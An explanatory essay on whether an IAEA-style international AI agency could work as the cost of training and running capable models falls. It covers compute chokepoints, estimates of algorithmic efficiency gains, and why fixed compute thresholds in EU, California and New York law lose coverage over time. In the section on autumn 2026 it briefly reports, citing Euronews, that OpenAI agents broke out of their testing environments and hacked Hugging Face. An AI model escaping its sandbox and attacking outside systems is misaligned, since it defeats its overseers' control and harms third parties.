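# How falling costs of capability change the case for centralized international AI agencies

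## What a central AI agency would control, and why cost matters

Most proposals use "international AI agency" to mean a single body that acts for many states and has its own authority over advanced artificial intelligence. It could inspect the sites where companies build AI systems, license or restrict the work, or do the work itself. No such body exists. People usually look first to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It can do these checks because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few plants make either. In most proposals for AI, the input that could play the same part is the specialized chips that AI companies buy by the tens of thousands.

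Whether the substitution works depends a good deal on price. If a dangerous ability takes a billion dollars' worth of computing to produce, an agency has perhaps a dozen companies to watch. If better methods bring the price down to a few thousand dollars, the agency also has to watch universities, small firms, criminal groups and hobbyists, and its inspectors no longer have an obvious set of sites to visit.

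### Some terms

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

Training sets the numbers, called weights, that a model uses to compute its answers. A developer starts with random weights, has the model predict pieces of text, images or other data, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. A large training run processes trillions of words and occupies a data center for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to compute answers. One answer costs very little compared with a training run, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of users, or runs thousands of AI agents at once, needs many chips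 for inference too.

Both activities use compute, a term for computing work and the hardware that does it. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take one H100 about three thousand years at top speed, or 100,000 of them about a month at 40 percent of top speed. Those 100,000 chips draw around 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which makes the building that houses them hard to hide.

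### The work an agency might do

Inspection is the job closest to the IAEA's. Inspectors would visit large data centers, count the chips and compare what they find with the operator's usage reports. Belfield describes a way to do part of this remotely, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing.

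Under licensing, a developer would have to announce a large training run in advance, submit a risk assessment and wait for approval before starting. It might also need a second approval before release. Regulators would rather tie this requirement to dangerous abilities, but they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even after it has been released to the public. So they use training compute as a proxy and apply the rule to runs above a set threshold. In 2024, Belfield saw 10²⁶ FLOP emerging as the usual threshold.

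An agency could act earlier by controlling the supply of chips. It could register every advanced chip under a unique identity number, track changes in ownership, carry out random audits, and have member states refuse sales to buyers outside the rules. Under joint development, member states would pool money and chips to train the most advanced models together, and the agency would run the training it would otherwise have to police.

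Two other functions depend much less on hardware. An agency could set technical standards and run safety tests, which requires access to models and people who know how to test them. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is as useful for a model that cost ten thousand dollars as for one that cost a billion, provided someone hands the model over or publishes it. The agency could also collect incident reports, warn other countries and coordinate the response, much as the IAEA does in a radiation emergency.

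Some draft agreements go well beyond this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one example. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* outlines another, in which an international body would enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research.

### Three designs

Belfield's proposal closely follows the nuclear order. States would first tighten their own regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. An International AI Agency would then harmonize and monitor the national regimes. Like the IAEA, it would both promote research and share benefits, and develop safeguards and check compliance. Belfield thinks it could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on states to comply. It is modeled on the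 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Under the AI version, only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could carry out the frontier training runs itself.

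Belfield finds this plausible because the AI supply chain is so concentrated. Many of its steps have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59. Governments could focus on five to ten companies. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need tens of millions of H100-equivalents (each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip), five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. He acknowledges that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers got better at spreading a training run over many sites. The projection also covers only the largest run of 2030. An agency worried about misuse may need to know more about what it will cost that year to build something as capable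 as GPT-4.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more drastic design, a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. A single developer is easier to secure than ten, and it has no rival to race. But they left aside the question of how states would enforce the moratorium. It has to hold against everyone who could afford to break it, and cheaper training makes that group larger.

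Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organization certify jurisdictions and leave individual companies to national regulators. The organization would check whether a country's rules and enforcement meet a common standard, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also deny those jurisdictions chips. Cheaper training would not weaken the ban's leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe or the United States, but the ban would have no leverage over people who have nothing to sell.

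### One body or several

All of this assumes that one central body is a good idea. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, 2020) examined that assumption by looking at how international regimes had fared in fields such as trade and the environment. It found two considerations in favor. A central institution has political weight that many small ones lack. It also saves effort, because states, especially poor ones, can send their few experts to one forum instead of a dozen.

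They weighed this against the risk that a central body would be slow and brittle, and against a trade-off between breadth and depth, since strict rules deter states from joining and rules mild enough for everyone achieve little. Trade negotiations show how slow the process can get. The first round of tariff talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in 1947, took less than a year among some twenty countries. The Uruguay round, with more than a hundred, ran from 1986 to 1994. Other considerations depended on the body's design. For instance, a good central body might stop states from shopping around for the friendliest forum, but such shopping is sometimes useful, and separate institutions sometimes learn to coordinate by themselves. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad structure could be worse than staying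 fragmented.

Slowness seems the most serious of these objections when costs are falling. Training compute grew ten-thousandfold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about half the time the Uruguay round of trade negotiations took. An agency that needed a similar round to revise its compute threshold would spend much of its time enforcing one that no longer matched what its founders intended.

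Others lost interest in a single agency for more political reasons. Less than a year after the first wave of proposals in 2023, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington research institute, judged that the search for one institutional solution had faded because the problems were too varied, there were too many actors, and the geopolitics was too difficult. Many people expected overlapping institutions instead.

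### Four conditions for a chokepoint

Inspection, licensing, chip control and joint development all depend on a chokepoint, which is an input that the activity needs and that somebody can use to stop it. An input can be a chokepoint only if it meets four conditions.

- It is necessary. Nobody can do the work without it.
- It is scarce. Few suppliers provide it, and the work takes more of it than people can pick up unnoticed.
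- It is visible. Outsiders can tell who has it, ideally without the owner's help.
- It is possible to withhold. Whoever controls the supply is able, and willing, to refuse.

Nuclear material does well on all four. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that weapons need specific materials such as plutonium, tritium and uranium enriched above 90 percent, that these give off signatures so distinctive that routine inspections can find the tiniest traces, and that a country cannot build the weapon without them. It describes AI, by contrast, as essentially software with general uses. This is a good argument about finished models, because the weights of a published model are not scarce, outsiders cannot see who holds a copy, and nobody can take them back. The argument is weaker for training, which the article acknowledges can require heavy investment and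 supercomputers. Belfield's scheme depends on training having those requirements.

Necessity and scarcity both depend on cost, as uranium enrichment shows. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in a building that covered more than forty acres. Few states could pay for such a plant or the electricity to run it. The gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules drift outward, later did the same separation with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity, in halls that could pass for ordinary factories. The giant plant was no longer necessary, and enrichment capacity became less scarce because more states could afford it. Uranium itself was still necessary, so inspectors could still track it.

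The same can happen with AI chips even if the chips themselves do not change. A license requirement that applies to clusters of 100,000 processors does not cover a project that needs 500. Training would still require chips, but too few for an agency to hope to count them or keep them from anyone.

### Where the debate stood in autumn 2026

Interest in international control of AI rose sharply in September 2026. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) attributed the rise to warnings from company insiders and incidents in which AI had escaped human control. In the best-known incident, in July, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to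 the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On September 16 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, told AFP that states should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the fuller version in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she adds that the United States and China would have to agree, and concedes that the Security Council's paralysis is a problem. She does not say in the interview what inspectors would inspect. According to Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*, Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA and was also a candidate, had offered relatively little on how to govern AI. He has called the technology "in and by itself neutral."

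In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had already reaffirmed the May 2023 call by The Elders, a group of former leaders, for an international AI safety body. She and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, had also supported what The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* describes as binding global safeguards. Their two precedents work very differently, however. Health authorities govern infectious disease through surveillance, reporting and a quick response, not by withholding an input.

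Much of what others proposed in New York was closer to the public health precedent than to the nuclear one. Secretary-General António Guterres called for work toward a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight (China Daily, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on September 23 and, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these measures requires a chokepoint. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, wanted licensing before development and again before release, but he addressed that demand to each country separately.

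Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines on September 7. A week later, he called voluntary self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter carried in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026).

The United States refused. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." This is close to a veto on a chip-based agency, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and the power to withhold them therefore lies largely with the US government. The UN's existing AI bodies are the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July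 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Neither can inspect a data center or license a training run, though *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the achievements of Guterres's tenure.

The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubted that the obstacle was only political. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (October 5, 2026), he called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, he said that verifying one would be practically impossible. His reasons were that advanced projects may be secret and that the technology has a great many users, often has both civilian and military uses, spreads fast and can be built into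 many other systems. Most of these points concern finished models, and he seems right about those because they give an inspector little to inspect. Only the point about secrecy applies to training, and it is much stronger for a project that needs 500 chips than for one that needs 100,000.

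## How fast the cost of a given AI capability falls

If a training run needs 100,000 chips today but will need only 500 in a few years, an agency that plans to inspect data centers will want to know how long it has before that happens. Published estimates of how fast the cost of AI falls range from roughly twofold to several hundredfold per year. Some of this range reflects uncertainty, but much of it arises because people use the same words for four different costs, one of which is rising.

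### Four costs

Reaching a capability first costs the most, because the developer pays for researchers, data and failed experiments as well as the final training run. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates of at least $4.6 million for the compute that trained GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Part of that money presumably pays for serving customers, so it overstates the cost of being first, but the upward trend is clear enough.

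Training a model to reproduce an existing capability is much cheaper than developing that capability first, because later developers have better methods and cheaper chips, and already know that it can be done. Pilz and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Training a model to classify 93 percent of them correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed that it could match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of what the original had cost two years earlier.

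Copying a finished model has always cost almost nothing, but the wait before somebody publishes comparable weights varies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts that wait at a year or less for models that fit on a consumer graphics card.

The last cost is that of running a model, per answer or per completed task. An agency that licenses training runs is concerned mainly with the cost of reproduction, because that determines how many developers it must watch. But most of the dramatic recent figures are for running costs, because companies publish their prices and seldom disclose what they spend on training.

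### The price of an answer

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They summarize a longer study by Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, which used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. On average the cost fell 47 percent a quarter, which leaves about one thirteenth of the original cost after a year. It fell faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly in games, at 7- to 10-fold.

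In their most striking example, the cost fell faster than any of these averages. At the end of January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

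Most of the difference comes from how recently the score had been reached when the measurement starts. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The 13-fold average mixes newly reached scores with older ones, while the GPQA example apparently starts when the 75 percent level was still new. If the rate slows steadily between those two values, the cost would fall roughly 140-fold over the first 18 months. The choice of end points probably explains much of the rest. The lowest price drops in steps, whenever a developer releases a cheaper model, and the GPQA comparison runs from the launch of an expensive model to the launch of a very cheap one.

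Roodman and Bye suggest that the early plunge happens partly because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals arrive. In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate this effect from technical progress. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens (word fragments) each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider offered at the time. They then estimated how the logarithm of that cost changed over time with the score held constant. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

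To remove the premium, they repeated the exercise with open-weight models alone. Any provider can run these, so competition should keep the markup small. They also divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one). As in Roodman and Bye's data, prices fell fastest at the harder levels. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

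Over the same period, the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and reason at length before they answer. Even so, matching the abilities of the previous year's best model became cheaper.

Zhu (2026) found a slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, prices only about halved in a year, a fall of 0.73 log points. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu measures the whole market, whereas the steeper estimates track the cheapest model that can do a given task. A criminal would probably look for that model, so an agency worried about misuse should probably give the steeper estimates more weight. All of these estimates depend on benchmarks. When Zhu dropped benchmarks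 flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, the index's annual rate of change shifted by 0.49 log points, which is large relative to the original fall of 0.73.

The threefold annual fall in running costs does not show that training has become cheaper at the same pace, although some estimates for training are close to that figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares a 3.2-fold annual fall in running costs with a halving of required training compute every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, and concludes that the two agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the match as a coincidence between largely unrelated quantities and attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation.

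A developer can often cut the running cost of a model by spending more on training, so a model with a low running cost may have been very expensive to train. By one estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cutting inference compute tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute.

### From dollars to performance

For training, Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model with two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on a training run. Hardware price-performance, *f*ₕ, converts the dollars into a compute budget, measured in operations. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, then converts the operations into performance, *p*:

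*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Performance here means what a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. Capabilities are what the model can do in the world, such as fixing a software bug. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

Over time, chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better methods get more performance out of each operation. The same sum of money therefore buys more performance next year than this year. On a graph with dollars on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the whole curve moves up and to the left.

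This shift in the curve has two effects. A given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can afford to train a model of that level, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys more performance, for the biggest spender as well as everyone else.

They illustrate it with three developers whose budgets stay constant: a large investor trying to push the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At the start, nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the company after two, and the individual or small group after three. By then the large investor has moved well past X and may have found other capabilities that nobody else can yet reproduce.

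How long other developers have to wait depends on how performance rises with compute, which the model doesn't specify. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, as it roughly does in practice, the performance gap between two developers depends only on the ratio of their budgets. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget then lags by the time it takes efficiency to rise a hundredfold.

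Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and most of the changes favor the leader. Budgets have grown, with investment by AI companies rising thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4. But some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains little from further efficiency there and everyone else catches up. The calculation also applies only to people who train their own models, not to those who download or steal the weights.

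### Training the same capability again

Putting numbers into the model requires an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most careful recent attempt at one. AI models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so measuring capability over more than a year or two requires combining tests. The paper fits a single scale to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent.

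They then related the capability *C* of each model to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

In this model, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and *b* reflects how good the methods are. The estimate of *k* is 0.168, an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If capability is held constant, the log of training compute, log *F*, can therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is roughly 6, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. The estimate excludes distilled models, so it applies to training a model without the help of a stronger one.

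The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The gain is fivefold a year with the value from the first Llama generation, fourfold with Llama 2's, and twentyfold with Llama 3.1's. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from onefold, meaning no progress, to fiftyfold.

Other surveys of the evidence give similarly wide ranges. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three- to sixtyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates whose error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The estimates are imprecise because developers often do not disclose their training compute, so researchers have to fit trends to a few data points. Most of the estimates also leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model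 to reason step by step or follow instructions. The article's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, though it warns that this guess could easily change.

Still, it is useful to see what the central figure implies. Take a training run that costs $100 million in compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year and hardware price-performance doubles every two years, the pace that Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips. A doubling every two years is a factor of 1.41 a year, close to the 1.5 that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives as the average over six decades. Together they cut the cost by 6 × 1.41, or about 8.5, each year. The run costs $1 million once 8.5 raised to the number of years equals 100:

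*t* = log 100 / log 8.5 ≈ 2.2 years

Over those 2.2 years, better algorithms cut the cost about 47-fold, while better chips cut it only about twofold. After another 2.2 years, the price falls to $10,000. With algorithmic gains alone, a run that needed 100,000 chips would need 500 after about three years.

The frontier would keep advancing in the meantime. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the leader's newest run would cost around $1.5 billion by the time the cost of the old one had fallen to $1 million.

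The answer changes a lot with the assumed rate of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Combined fall in cost per year | Time for a $100 million run to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | 8.5-fold | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | 14-fold | 1.7 years |
| 50-fold | 71-fold | 1.1 years |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Ho and colleagues' range. Thirteen years would give an agency ample time to negotiate a treaty and build an inspectorate, while one year would barely be enough to hire the staff. Most of the evidence points to between one and a half and four years.

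The calculation covers only the compute for one successful run. A newcomer would also need good data and people who know how to train large models, and would probably waste some runs. The calculation also assumes the newcomer gets the full sixfold gain every year, as the leader does.

### Who gets the gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They started from an earlier estimate, also by Ho and others, that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed recent improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of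 ten. When they included published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total was still less than a factor of 100.

The missing gain seems to depend on size. Training experiments at a range of small scales compared two designs. The LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, was the standard design until about 2017. The transformer, which relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, underlies nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

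The same trend, extended to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of only 2.6. DeepMind worked out that balance with its Chinchilla model in 2022. For a very small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be just twentyfold, less than the hardware gain from Moore's law over a decade.

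The curve on the graph has become steeper as well as moving to the left. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones. This is right for a fixed budget, because the performance effect has been much stronger for large developers.

Even developers with small budgets can get the full saving, because it depends on the level of performance they want to reproduce, not on the size of their budget. By these figures, a developer in 2023 who wanted to match what an LSTM could do with 10²² FLOP would have needed only about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with a transformer, a 3,360-fold saving.

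A developer can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once. Today's frontier models already use transformers with a sensible balance of data and size, so anyone who reproduces them starts with those gains. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters with mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each word. The efficiency advantage of successively larger models of this type grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. If most past progress came from one-time switches like the one to transformers, the sixfold rate may be too high for a $100 million run that already uses modern methods, and the wait would be longer than 2.2 years. Ho and colleagues say that their method assumes the same rate at every scale, and that they lacked the data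 to check this.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the experiments as conclusive evidence of the bias toward large scale. Epoch AI takes the result seriously in its survey of software progress but is more skeptical, and there are some grounds for that. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also leave out post-training and improvements in data, and models have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

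Better data may have contributed more to falling costs than better model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the two in a small-scale experiment. For model design, it went from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open research model. For data, it went from a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. On a simple reading of the results, most of the gain came from the data. This matters for access because UltraFineWeb is public, so a university can download it as easily as Google can.

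The most direct evidence on reproduction comes from released models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 to find the smallest training run that reached 15 percent, after correction for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from about 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. That is at least sixfold a year, in line with Ho and colleagues' findings, and it happened after everyone had switched to transformers. A single H100 could do the smaller run in about ten weeks. With small developers included, the drop was close to 8,000-fold.

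Fifteen percent is a low threshold, though, and some of these models may have learned from stronger ones. Progress common to the whole field cut the compute required by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The remaining gains depended on who trained the model, with some developers up to 61 times more efficient than others. At the frontier, by contrast, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start.

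It seems that access to older capabilities has spread about as fast as the simple model predicts, while the frontier has stayed with those who can pay for it. It is harder to say whether this would continue under an international agreement, because the agreement would change what researchers work on. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress considerably, since the benefits of some methods appear only in large runs. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that under a long-term compute constraint, developers might turn to algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A cap on the largest runs could therefore delay new capabilities at the frontier while making existing ones cheaper to reproduce.

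## Why a fixed compute threshold stops catching dangerous models

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have each written into law a training-compute threshold above which an AI model gets special attention. These thresholds stay the same while the compute needed for any given capability shrinks several-fold a year. A developer who would have had to cross a threshold to build a certain model in 2025 may be able to build an equally capable one in 2028 while staying well below it.

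### What the laws count

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so.

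California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer comes under the law once it starts training a model above the threshold. It must then publish a transparency report with each such model it releases, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, according to the National Law Review. A model below the threshold needs no report, even if it is the developer's most capable.

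New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law.

California's threshold is harder to change than Europe's. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first report due by January 1, 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does reasonably well on all three, but a definition based on dangerous abilities wouldn't let developers know before training whether the law will apply.

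The yearly review was a response to the worry that the threshold would become too low. According to Orrick, cheaper computing and continued investment could push more and more models over it, including those of developers the legislature never meant to regulate. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. They make the threshold too high, because developers can train equally dangerous models with less compute.

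### How long a threshold lasts

A short calculation gives the time until a capability drops below a threshold. Let *F* be the compute that the capability needs today, *T* the threshold, and *g* the factor by which algorithmic efficiency rises each year. After *t* years, the capability needs *F* / *g*ᵗ. It reaches the threshold when

*F* / *g*ᵗ = *T*

Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*F* / *T*) / ln(*g*)

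Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the threshold is 10²⁴, the level at which some draft treaties would cap training. The ratio is 100. With threefold yearly gains the threshold covers the ability for 4.2 years, and with sixfold gains for 2.6 years. The same starting point gives these times for other thresholds:

| Threshold | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
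|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, each tenfold cut in the threshold keeps that ability covered for another 1.3 years. To cover it indefinitely, regulators would have to divide the threshold by six every year.

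The formula assumes that *g* is the same at every scale, which is probably wrong. Davidson (2026), like Gundlach and colleagues, notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. The required compute would then fall more slowly as it approaches the threshold. Suppose the gains are sixfold a year between 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP and threefold from there to 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁴ then lasts 3.4 years, instead of 2.6 with sixfold gains throughout. Regulators gain about 0.8 years, which is less than the uncertainty from *g* itself.

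Regulators also don't know *F* in advance. They learn it when somebody trains a model and discovers the ability, and by then the time has already started.

### What happens when regulators lower the threshold

Lowering the threshold every year brings in more projects that nobody has reason to worry about. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its top speed and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, one of 10²⁴ costs $1.4 million, and one of 10²² costs $14,000. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore covers a few of the richest companies in the world, while lowering it to 10²² would also bring in graduate students.

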